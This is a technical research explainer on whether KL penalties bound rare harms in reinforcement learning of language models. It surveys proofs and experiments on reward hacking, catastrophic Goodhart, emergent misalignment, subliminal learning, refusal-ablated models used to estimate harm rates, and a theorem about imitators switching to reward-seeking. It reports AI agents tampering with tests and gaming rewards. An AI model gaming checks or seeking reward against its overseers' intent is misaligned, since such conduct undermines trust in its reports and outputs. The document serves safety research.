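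*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, says that nearly every GRPO implementation still has the k3 error. It advises developers to record which estimator they used and whether it was in the reward or the loss. Even a correct KL value in the log can't replace that record, because k3 can estimate KL(Q‖P) accurately while its gradient penalizes KL(P‖Q). To use the logged value as a KL budget, developers also need to know which prompts it covers, which model wrote the responses, and the largest values as well as the mean.

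## Does real training move towards the harms that the bound allows?

The exact limit describes the worst model that fits within a KL budget, but training optimizes for reward rather than for harm. A rare harm becomes more likely when harmful outputs earn more reward than harmless ones, or when training on one task happens to change how the model behaves on others. Theory explains the first cause fairly well, but most of what researchers know about the second comes from experiments.

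### What ideal training does to a rare harm

The best possible model under a KL penalty is the reward-tilted reference,

Q*(y) = P(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where the rescaling constant Z is the average of e^(r/β) over the reference model's outputs. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, credit the formula to several earlier papers, including one by Korbak and colleagues from 2022.

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, give a short proof. Solving the formula for the reward gives r(y) = β · ln[Q*(y)/P(y)] + β · ln Z. Putting this into the training objective turns it into

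objective = β · ln Z − β · KL(Q‖Q*).

The first term is the same for every model. The second term is zero when Q equals Q* and negative otherwise, so Q* is the unique best model.

The formula also limits how much likelier any output can become. Its likelihood ratio is e^(r(y)/β)/Z, and Z, being an average, is at least as large as the smallest value of e^(r/β). If the highest and lowest possible rewards differ by R, no ratio can exceed e^(R/β). The same cap holds for any set of outputs, so

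q ≤ p · e^(R/β).

This is the relative guarantee that a KL budget alone could not give, but it is useful only when β is large. For a reward between 0 and 1, the cap is a factor of about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and about 70 billion at β = 0.04. Guaranteeing that no harm becomes more than twice as likely requires a β of at least 1.44. Below about 0.07, the cap no longer stops a one-in-a-million harm from becoming certain. These figures assume that β multiplies the divergence of the whole output. If the software instead averages the penalty over 1,000 tokens, a nominal β of 0.1 acts like 0.0001.

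Whether a harm's probability gets close to the cap depends on which other outputs earn the reward. At the optimum, q/p equals the average of e^(r/β) over the reference model's harmful outputs, divided by its average over all the reference model's outputs. The table applies this formula to a one-in-a-million harm, with β = 0.1 and a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

| Harmful outputs that earn the reward | Harmless outputs that earn it | KL(Q*‖P) in nats | Largest q that this divergence allows | Actual q |
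|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | none | 0.19 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| all | 1 in 100 | 4.6 | 38% | 0.01% |
| all | half | 0.69 | 6.8% | 2 in a million |
| half | half | 0.69 | 6.8% | 1 in a million |
| none | half | 0.69 | 6.8% | 1 in 11 billion |

In the first row, harm is the only way to earn the reward, so q reaches the limit. In the fourth row, harm and reward are independent, and the harm rate doesn't change, although the divergence is more than three times as large as in the first row. In the last row, training makes the harm about 11,000 times rarer. The last three rows have the same divergence, so they can't be told apart by KL alone.

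A pass-or-fail reward puts a second cap on how much likelier an output can become, whatever the value of β. As β shrinks, the ideal model approaches the reference model restricted to its successful outputs. If the reference model succeeds with probability s, this restriction makes each successful output 1/s times as likely, which is the cap. On a task that the reference model solves half the time, the probability of a harmful output can at most double. Hard tasks are riskier because the cap is higher. Suppose a coding agent solves a problem honestly once in 10,000 attempts and passes the tests by tampering with them once in a million. With a very small β, about 1% of the ideal model's answers to that problem are tampered ones, a roughly 10,000-fold increase.

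### Why a trained network may differ from the optimum

These results describe the exact optimum, Q*. A model can score almost as well as Q* and still produce a rare harm much more often, because a KL limit to Q* has the same weakness as a KL limit to the reference. By the rewritten objective, a model that scores ε below the maximum has a KL divergence of ε/β from Q*. If β is 0.1 and the shortfall is 0.01, the divergence is 0.1 nats, and a harm that Q* produces once in a million outputs could occur in up to 1.2% of the model's outputs. If β is 0.001, the same shortfall allows up to 76%.

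Training can also produce poor models before it reaches a good one, as Huang and colleagues proved for REINFORCE. Hsu and colleagues describe a way to approximate the optimum without training. The reference model writes N candidates, and the software picks one with probability proportional to e^(r/β). This approaches Q* as N grows, but for a finite N it can raise an output's probability at most N-fold, the same limit as best-of-N sampling.

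The formula also treats every prompt separately, whereas a network uses the same weights for all of them. If a developer trains only on mathematics, the objective does not reward answers to questions about poisons, and usually does not penalize them either, so an ideal learner would not need to change them. A real network may change them anyway, because an update that helps with mathematics also changes weights that the network uses for those answers.

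### Safety after training on checkable answers

Cho and colleagues make the most direct case that KL-penalized training is safe when the reward comes from checkable answers. They model generation in two stages. The model first picks a "token path", a general pattern of response, and then writes the tokens. They assume that the path alone determines the probability of a successful answer, g, and of a safe one, s. The optimum then multiplies each path's probability by w = e^(g/β) and rescales, which changes the average safety by

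Cov(s, w) / E[w],

with both quantities computed under the reference model. If safety and success are independent, the covariance is zero and the safety rate stays the same, as in the fourth row of the table above.

When independence fails, the paper shows that the safety rate can change by at most the square root of the chi-squared divergence, which is the average squared likelihood ratio under the reference model, minus 1. This limit is correct but rarely informative. With a pass-or-fail reward and a small β, the chi-squared divergence is about 1/s − 1, where s is now the reference model's success rate. The limit is at least 100 percentage points for any problem that the reference model solves less than half the time, and 31 points for a problem that it solves 91% of the time. The proof loses precision by replacing the average squared safety score with 1. The same argument applied to the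 harm rate would keep a factor of √p and give a much tighter limit.

Cho and colleagues used a β of 0.0001 for their 7-billion-parameter models and 0.001 for the 32-billion-parameter one. The other cap, e^(1/β), is therefore at least e^1000, which is too large to help.

Their experiments compare six pairs of models from the Qwen2.5 family, before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics or code. They trained three of the resulting models themselves and took the other three from public releases. Each model answered 1,418 prompts from five collections:

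- 178 requests for hate speech
- 40 on polarizing topics such as immigration
- 100 about physical safety
- 100 harmful questions
- 1,000 varied harmful prompts from a dataset called BeaverTails

One automated judge gave each answer a harmfulness score from 0 to 4, and a second decided whether it was harmful or not.

The share of harmful answers fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points across all pairs and collections (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 4.1). The average score barely changed. In two models that other groups had fine-tuned on written-out reasoning, the share of harmful answers rose by an average of 24.8 points. Cho and colleagues conclude that training on checkable rewards maintains safety.

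Their detailed results are less reassuring. These are the shares of harmful answers on BeaverTails, the largest collection.

| Starting model | Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | mathematics, GRPO | 26.1% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | mathematics, GRPO | 62.6% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | mathematics, REINFORCE++ | 62.6% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | code, GRPO | 14.3% | 14.9% |
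| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | mathematics, GRPO | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | mathematics, GRPO | 9.9% | 15.7% |

The rate rose in four of the six pairs. It fell sharply in the other two, which both started from a mathematics model that answered most harmful requests harmfully. The rate rose in all three pairs that started from an instruction-tuned model, the kind a developer would be most likely to use as a safe reference. The rise for the 32-billion-parameter model is nearly four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, although the same model showed no clear change on the four smaller collections.

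Another weakness of the comparison with fine-tuning on written-out reasoning is that the fine-tuned models learned much more. On a hard mathematics competition, the reinforcement-learning run on the 32-billion-parameter model raised accuracy from 13.3% to 16.7%, while the two fine-tuned models reached 60.0% and 53.3%. The fine-tuned models had also changed more, which may partly explain the difference in safety.

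None of these tests could detect a rare harm. If a model answered all 1,418 prompts safely, the 95% upper limit on its harm rate would still be about 0.2%, and for the smallest collection alone it would be about 7%. If an update raised the rate of a particular harm from one in a million to one in 10,000, there would be an 87% chance that none of the 1,418 answers showed it. For harms that occur in a large share of answers to hostile prompts, the results suggest that training on mathematics with a negligible penalty has a modest effect that varies from model to model.

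### Rewards with extreme errors

Checkable rewards are bounded, but many reward models can give any score, and their errors can be large. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that under some reward distributions, a model can earn an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model.

The result depends on the tail of the reward distribution under the reference model, meaning how quickly very high rewards become rare. A tail is heavy if the probability of a reward above t shrinks more slowly, as t grows, than any exponential e^(−at) with a > 0. Power laws have heavy tails, and the normal distribution has a light one.

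The construction starts with a high threshold t. It raises the total probability of all outputs with a reward above t to c/t, for some constant c, and lowers the probability of the others in proportion. This is the worst-case model from the exact limit, with "reward above t" in place of "harmful". The outputs above the threshold each score at least t and occur with probability c/t, so they add at least c to the average reward. The divergence is roughly

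(c/t) · ln[1/P(reward > t)].

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so as t rises, the divergence falls towards zero but the gain in reward does not.

The table shows an example with c = 10 and a tail in which the probability of a reward above t is 1/t³. The average reward rises by about 15 in every row.

| Threshold t | Probability of a higher reward under P | Under Q | Likelihood ratio | KL(Q‖P) in nats |
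|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | one in a billion | 1% | 10⁷ | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.01% | 10¹¹ | 0.0024 |
| 10 million | 10⁻²¹ | one in a million | 10¹⁵ | 0.000034 |

If the probability of a reward above t were e^(−t) instead, the same construction would require a divergence of close to 10 nats in every row. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that when the reward has a light tail, a limited divergence allows only a limited gain in reward.

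The penalized optimum doesn't exist for a heavy-tailed reward. Z, the average of e^(r/β), is infinite at every β, so the tilted probabilities can't be rescaled to sum to 1. For any model and any penalty strength, another model does better on the training objective. A model with a limited response length has finitely many outputs and therefore a highest reward, so its reward can't strictly be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues count a reward as heavy-tailed in practice if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well.

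They call the outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. Suppose the measured reward is the output's true value plus an error, and only the error has a heavy tail. As the divergence approaches zero, the average true value approaches the reference model's, while the measured reward can grow without limit. Users of such a model would notice little, because in the last row the extreme outputs appear only once in a million responses. But if those outputs are also dangerous, training has made them 10¹⁵ times more likely at a divergence that most developers would treat as zero.

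The proof shows that such models exist and score well, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary KL penalty, the divergence and the reward would more likely both grow, possibly with real improvement. They are more pessimistic about a fixed KL budget. In their toy model, the trainer can adjust the true quality of responses, how often the model exploits an error in the reward, and how extreme each exploit is. Once exploits account for most of the reward, giving up quality to make them more extreme raises the reward more than making them less frequent does, so true quality probably ends near where it started. A bounded reward prevents unlimited growth in reward, but for some tasks it creates another error. For example, a trading agent with a capped reward would have no incentive to avoid very large losses.

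In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) also find that a KL limit can fail under heavy-tailed rewards. They prove that limiting a stricter divergence keeps the reward gain finite for a broad family of such tails.

### The tails of actual reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and used Starling to score 16,000 short texts from a Llama chat model. The smaller model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the chat model's texts were roughly normal, which indicates a light tail. It was unclear whether Starling's scores on random tokens also had a light tail.

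Random samples rarely include the most extreme scores, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The highest-scoring sequence they found got 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model's texts, and the chat model gave it a probability of about e^(−1340). A model that wrote this sequence 1% of the time would diverge from the chat model by 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 in average reward, which is very little for that much divergence.

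This is moderately good evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in those two reward models. But a sample of 16,000 is too small to show what happens in one-in-a-billion outputs, and the search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. Later reward models, or rewards from other sources such as financial returns, could also have different tails.

A light tail doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error and the true value are independent, both have light tails and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty enough makes the true value arbitrarily high. This can fail if the two are dependent. In one of their counterexamples, the error averages zero at every level of true value but varies only for mediocre outputs. Selecting for very high scores then yields mostly mediocre outputs with large positive errors, and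 the average true value falls back to its starting level. They suspect that such dependence explains why earlier experiments found quality falling under heavy optimization, even though reward models appear to have light tails.

Larger measurements support this suspicion. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, used six current reward models to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. If both sets of scores are normal, best-of-N sampling improves at first and then gets worse, because the wrong answers eventually supply the highest score. Their estimate of the N at which wrong answers catch up is

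exp[(difference in means)² / (2 · (difference in standard deviations)²)].

Suppose right and wrong answers are equally common, right answers score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 1.25. Wrong answers then catch up with right ones at about 3,000 samples, where the divergence is at most 8 nats. The penalized optimum starts to favor wrong answers when β falls below about 0.28, also at a divergence of about 8 nats. A moderate KL constraint can therefore prevent the failure when the tails are light, but heavy tails can allow it at almost no divergence.

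In experiments, the KL penalty helps when the reward model is imperfect. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that, with an ordinary reward model, training gave much better results with the penalty than without it. The result reversed with a reward model designed to underestimate unfamiliar responses, and the paper concludes that the penalty is unnecessary in that case.

### When narrow training causes broad misbehavior

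In all these cases, training rewards the bad output, if only by mistake. Emergent misalignment can produce harmful outputs that training did not reward. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a model fine-tuned to write code with hidden security flaws could also suggest self-harm in reply to an everyday question, although its training data contained no such advice.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested whether a KL penalty prevents emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four sets of subtly harmful answers, about code, law, medicine and security, with 5,400 training examples in each. One version of the training added a penalty of 0.1 times the KL divergence from the original model. They then asked 24 variants of open-ended questions unrelated to the training data, and GPT-4o-mini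 judged the answers. An answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent and scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment. The original model gave misaligned answers 0.08% of the time.

| Training data | Misaligned on general questions, no penalty | With KL penalty | Misaligned in the trained domain, no penalty | With KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 51.6% | 25.7% |
| Law | 25.3% | 2.2% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
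| Medicine | 19.8% | 1.6% | 51.7% | 35.8% |
| Security | 26.3% | 2.0% | 16.8% | 6.6% |

The penalty removed between 90% and 92% of the broad misbehavior, and a 32-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern. But the misbehavior rate was still about 5 times the original model's after training on code, and 20 to 28 times after the other three. These multiples are rough, because each figure comes from a single run and the 0.08% baseline is probably based on very few answers. Even so, a defense can keep the increase small in percentage points and still allow a large relative increase in behavior that used to be rare.

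The software computed the KL divergence on the fine-tuning texts, using prefixes from the dataset instead of the model's own outputs. The penalty therefore never measured how the model answered general questions, so no KL bound explains the benefit. The penalty must have worked indirectly, by restricting how the weights changed.

The penalty also made it harder for the model to learn the bad advice it was fine-tuned on, as the last two columns show. That advice stands in for any narrow behavior a customer might want to teach. Kaczér and colleagues also measured the penalty's effect on learning harmless tasks.

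| Task | Before training | Trained without penalty | Trained with KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra with the usual symbols | 40.8% | 37.0% | 48.2% |
| Algebra with the symbols' meanings swapped, three versions | 0–1% | 30–38% | 0–1% |
| Questions about texts in Faroese | 0% | 41.6% | 44.6% |
| School mathematics, by reinforcement learning | 66.3% | 90.7% | 87.7% |

With the penalty, the model learned nothing when the symbols had new meanings, because the original model gave every correct answer a very low probability. It learned Faroese slightly better with the penalty than without it. A KL penalty applies to harmful and useful departures from the reference model alike, so how much it limits learning depends on how unlikely the new task's correct outputs are under that model.

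Another defense tested by Kaczér and colleagues did better overall than the KL penalty. They mixed in 5% ordinary instruction data, choosing examples that misaligned models predict much worse than the aligned model does. General misalignment fell to between 0.3% and 1.5%, lower than with the KL penalty on all four datasets, and the model still learned the narrow task. The model gave more incoherent answers than it did with the KL penalty, but fewer than after ordinary fine-tuning.

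The protection may not last once the penalty is removed. Kaczér and colleagues report a finding by Soligo and colleagues (2026) that a KL penalty suppresses emergent misalignment, but that the misbehavior spreads again after minimal further training without the penalty. Soligo and colleagues attribute emergent misalignment to general misbehavior being easier to learn than misbehavior in one domain, because it takes a smaller change to the weights and is a more stable solution. On this account, the penalty holds the model at a solution that ordinary training would leave, so a system that keeps learning could lose the protection in one later stage without the penalty.

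How quickly such behavior appears and disappears is hard to measure, though. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but most of this effect came from a difference in response length between the good and bad examples. With lengths equalized, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) finds that stopping training early prevents misalignment for insecure code, where the model learns the task before the misbehavior spreads, but not for reckless medical advice, where the task and the misbehavior develop together.

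The timing of the penalty also matters in a related problem called subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from training data that seems unrelated to that trait. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, prompted teacher models to love a particular animal and had them write solutions to mathematics problems. They removed any solution that mentioned the animal and trained copies of the original models on the rest. Without a KL penalty, the probability of naming the animal as a favorite rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points across five models. With a penalty that stayed at full strength for the first third of training and then faded to zero, it rose by 0.85 points. The penalty reduced the average gain in mathematics accuracy only slightly, from 23.0 points to 22.2, although one model's gain fell by 7.3 points.

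Yanagisawa and colleagues found that a penalty applied only at the end worked worse than one applied at the start. The trait stayed mostly suppressed while the early penalty faded, which is hard to reconcile with the finding by Soligo and colleagues. The two studies differ in the trait and the training data, and Yanagisawa and colleagues penalized KL(P‖Q), the direction that gives the weaker guarantee for rare harms. They also measured the trait during a single training run, so their result doesn't show whether it would return in a later one.

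## How much does the guarantee depend on the reference model?

Every limit on q depends on p, the reference model's probability of harm. The developer has to estimate p, and an error in the estimate matters more for some guarantees than for others. If p is one in 100,000 instead of the supposed one in a million, a KL limit of 0.1 nats keeps q to at most 1.6% instead of 1.2%, which is a small difference. But a guarantee that q stays below two in a million fails, because the reference model's own probability of harm is higher than that.

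### What clean tests establish

If each independent trial causes harm with probability p, the chance of seeing no harm in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because ln 20 is about 3. After n clean trials, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that p is at most about 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule for n above 30, to remind surgeons that a record without complications doesn't mean zero risk.

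The table combines the rule with the exact KL limit. The last column gives the budget that keeps q below twice the tester's upper limit on p.

| Clean independent trials | 95% upper limit on p | Limit on q at K = 0.1 nats | Budget that keeps q below twice that limit on p (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 8.1% | 0.0039 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 3.7% | 3.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 300,000 | one in 100,000 | 1.6% | 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
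| 3 million | one in a million | 1.2% | 3.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 3 billion | one in a billion | 0.68% | 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

At a fixed budget of 0.1 nats, ten million times as much testing lowers the limit on q only from 8.1% to 0.68%. More testing supports a stricter guarantee about q only if the developer also shrinks the budget in proportion.

The rule assumes that the judge recognizes every harmful output. If it catches only half of them, the upper limit on p doubles to 6/n. The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and that their prompts are sampled from those the model will receive in use. A thousand answers to one prompt give an upper limit on the harm rate for that prompt but little information about the rate for other prompts.

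### Estimating harms too rare to sample

Several research groups have tried to estimate small probabilities without running millions of trials. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a simplified version of the task, which was to estimate how often a model ranks one particular token highest when its inputs are drawn at random from a specified distribution. They used models of one, two and four layers and eight input distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal characters. To find the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, they ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each distribution. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs, and ordinary sampling would rarely produce the event in that many.

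The first approach tested, importance sampling, draws inputs from a different distribution, chosen to make the event common, and then corrects for the change. If the new distribution makes an input 1,000 times more likely, an occurrence of the event on that input counts as a thousandth of an occurrence. The second approach, activation extrapolation, doesn't need to find an input that produces the event. Its best version records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs, splits each into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part. About 65,000 activations give more than four billion combinations, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the event.

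Importance sampling did best, followed by the recombination method. A simple bell-curve fit barely beat guessing a constant. But before scoring, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a correction fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, scored the methods on the same benchmark without this correction. Importance sampling often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens, while the recombination method overestimated probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens.

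Parulekar and Liu's own method keeps the activations that come closest to producing the token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats this in stages with a stricter threshold each time. If one in ten passes at each of six stages, the estimate is one in a million. This method was less biased than recombination, but its errors varied more from token to token. The ranking of the two methods depended on how heavily the scoring penalized underestimates.

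Underestimating p is the dangerous error for a KL guarantee. An estimate of zero would imply that q is zero at any finite budget, so a failed search for harmful inputs could look like a proof of safety. A method that reliably overestimates p would be safer, even if it is less accurate.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes a method that uses no samples and outperforms sampling. The method works for wide, simple networks with random weights, so it can't yet estimate p for a trained language model.

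In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to whole answers. They first sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most predictable answer, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. Over 10,000 samples per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one. To estimate such rates with less computation, they made an unsafe version of each model by adding a refusal-suppressing vector to its activations. They sampled from this version and weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version.

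The estimates generally agreed with those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 were enough for probabilities near one in 10,000. The comparison left out requests for which the 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful answer, so it doesn't show whether the method is accurate for probabilities near one in a million. The method also needs access to the model's weights.

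A forum post by Pernice and Aranguri, *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, describes another way to use an unsafe version of a model. They blended the predictions of Qwen 3 4B with those of a copy whose refusal mechanism had been removed. As the blend moved towards the original model, the logarithm of the compliance rate fell roughly in a straight line, which they extended to estimate the original's rate. The method matched ordinary sampling at identifying which requests the original model would obey at least once in 100,000 attempts, using up to 30 times fewer samples. This tests how well the method ranks requests, but doesn't show how close its estimated probabilities are to the true ones.

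Developers could also apply these methods to the updated model to estimate q directly. For a harm that a developer can name and a judge can recognize, this estimate may be more informative than a KL bound, which can allow q to be thousands of times p even when p is known exactly. The bound also covers harms nobody has thought to look for, but nobody has an estimate of p for those harms.

A developer could also try to lower p. Ordinary reinforcement learning directly reduces the probability of a bad output only when the model produces it, so progress slows as bad outputs become rare. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, train a second model to find low-reward outputs and use them to keep lowering their probability. In a toy test with two-token outputs, this method kept reducing the probability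 of swear words after standard methods had nearly stopped doing so, with almost no change in average reward. Making the reference model safer is worthwhile, but it tightens the KL guarantee only slightly, because the limit on q falls very slowly as p shrinks.

### A harm rate belongs to a set of prompts

Even a perfect estimate of p applies only to the prompts used to make it. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target model. For a request asking how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about five in a trillion with the original wording and 1.5 in a thousand with the worst rewording. If an update may add 0.1 nats of KL divergence on each prompt, q can be at most 0.5% for the original wording and 4.2% for the worst rewording.

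The choice of test prompts therefore partly determines p. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) explicitly define a random distribution over prompts before estimating how often a model writes extremely long or repetitive responses. They use another staged search, with as few as 200 evaluations. The estimates varied substantially between prompt distributions as well as between models. They advise treating the estimates as controlled comparisons, not as rates to expect in use.

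Harm in a larger deployment is easier to forecast if its prompts are of the same kind as the test prompts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure how likely each test prompt is to produce a given harmful output. They then use extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, to predict this probability for the worst prompt in a larger set. After a transformation, the highest probabilities should lie near a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fit this line to the ten worst test prompts and extend it to the larger set.

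The main test covered requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts that extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all the sizes and models tested, forecasts for the worst prompt were that close 72% of the time, and 34% of the forecasts were too low. The experiments extrapolated to at most 1,000 times as many prompts as the test set, always from the same source. Jones and colleagues didn't study what happens when users change what they ask.

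Real conversations give a more representative set of prompts. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took conversations with an earlier model, removed the last answer from each, and had the model awaiting release write a new one (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026). They tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior and compared the predicted rates with those seen after release. Predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, a form of reward hacking. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as how tools behaved.

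In their results, 11 of the 20 harm rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. For those 11, the simulation was usually more accurate than assuming no change, but it was no more accurate on average over all 20. Because the method counts harms in ordinary samples, it can't estimate a rate of one in a million without millions of conversations. It also replays past conversations, so it can't include situations that have never arisen.

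### An imitator is not the people it imitates

The theoretical objection by Cohen and colleagues centers on unprecedented situations. Developers may trust people never to do certain things, but the KL limit measures distance from a base model that learned to predict what those people wrote, rather than from the people themselves.

With an ordinary distance, such as miles, the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. KL divergence doesn't obey this rule, called the triangle inequality. Cohen and colleagues prove it with an example that has only two outcomes. Suppose the trusted people never take a certain action, while both the imitator and the updated model take it 0.5% of the time. The divergences are then:

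- from the people to the imitator, −ln(0.995), or about 0.005 nats
- from the updated model to the imitator, zero
- from the updated model to the people, infinite, because the updated model does something they never do

The same construction works however small the first two divergences have to be.

Part of the difficulty is that training on people's text reduces KL(people‖imitator), the direction that gives the weaker guarantee for rare harms. When this divergence is 0.1 nats, the imitator can give a probability of up to 9.5% to things the people never do. An update limited to 0.1 nats from the imitator could then raise that probability to 25%.

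The silent teacher in Cohen and colleagues' experiment probably illustrates the gap between a reference model and the people it imitates. A KL limit of 10 nats lets the agent concentrate on behavior that the reference model produces about once in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in response to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent was more than 10 nats from real teachers while staying within 10 nats of the model that imitates them.

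Testing the reference model directly avoids relying on its resemblance to people, but only for situations like those in the tests.

### Why something new can make reward-seeking cheap

Cohen and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that after a simple event that has never happened before, a policy can get nearly the highest possible reward within a limited KL budget, however safely the imitated people behaved. The reference model in the theorem is an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how people act. Each hypothesis is a program, and its initial weight halves with every extra bit of length. The imitator raises the weight of programs that predict people's past behavior well, and its own prediction is the weighted average of all the programs' predictions.

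The argument has four steps:

1. Take any program that has predicted people well so far. Write a second program that makes the same predictions until some event E happens and then switches to seeking reward.
2. The second program is longer only by the instructions for recognizing E, computing the reward and searching for a good plan, plus one number that describes the target reward. Call the extra length Δ bits. Its initial weight is then at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the first program.
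3. Until E happens, the two programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data about people can change the ratio of their weights.
4. This holds for every program in the mixture. When E happens, at least a fraction 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight therefore predicts reward-seeking.

An updated model that seeks reward in this way is at most 2^Δ times as likely as the imitator to produce any sequence of actions. Its KL divergence from the imitator is therefore at most Δ · ln 2 nats over the rest of its life. If Δ were 20 bits, that ratio would be at most about a million and the divergence at most 13.9 nats.

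Training the reference model on more data barely strengthens the guarantee. As the dataset grows, it includes more of the simple events, so the simplest event that hasn't yet occurred takes more bits to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that this number of bits grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare the problem to that of self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

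The theorem relies on strong idealizations. No computer can run the ideal imitator, Solomonoff induction, and the theorem establishes only that the reward-seeking policy exists within the budget. That policy is dangerous only if the reward is flawed so that nearly maximal reward requires harmful behavior, and if training can find the policy. The size of Δ also matters. A lifetime budget of 10 nats is only about 14 bits, and a program that recognizes an event and searches for plans would probably be much longer. The theorem is more worrying for a budget that keeps growing. A cap of 0.001 nats per token permits 1,000 nats over a million tokens, or about 1,400 bits.

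The teacher experiment supports part of the argument, since the agent switched to a simple, unlikely behavior and then continued it with little further increase in KL divergence. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't test whether behavior is simple because it earns the highest reward, and that both the reference model and the training were too weak to show the full failure.

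### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ideal imitator with a pessimistic one, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda developed in 2022. The pessimistic imitator keeps a set of the most plausible hypotheses about the trusted people and assigns each action its lowest probability under any of those hypotheses. Suppose a safe action has a probability of 90% and a risky one 10% under one hypothesis, while the safe action has a probability of 100% under another. The imitator then assigns 90% to the safe action and zero to the risky one. In the remaining 10% of cases, it asks a person what to do.

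If the true description of the people is in the imitator's set of hypotheses, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than they do. Dividing a policy's probability for an action by the imitator's therefore gives a ratio at least as large as dividing it by the people's. So a limit on the policy's KL divergence from the imitator also holds for its KL divergence from the people, which the triangle inequality could not establish. If the threshold for including hypotheses is low enough, the true description stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ.

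The drawback is that people must be available to help the system. The 2022 paper proves that the cubed probability of asking for help has a finite sum over all time, so the probability must eventually approach zero. At first, however, the hypotheses may disagree so much that the system can hardly act. The method also can't be computed exactly, and Cohen and colleagues left open how to approximate it. Training several models and using the lowest probability any of them assigns might be a start, but they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the models might all miss an important hypothesis.

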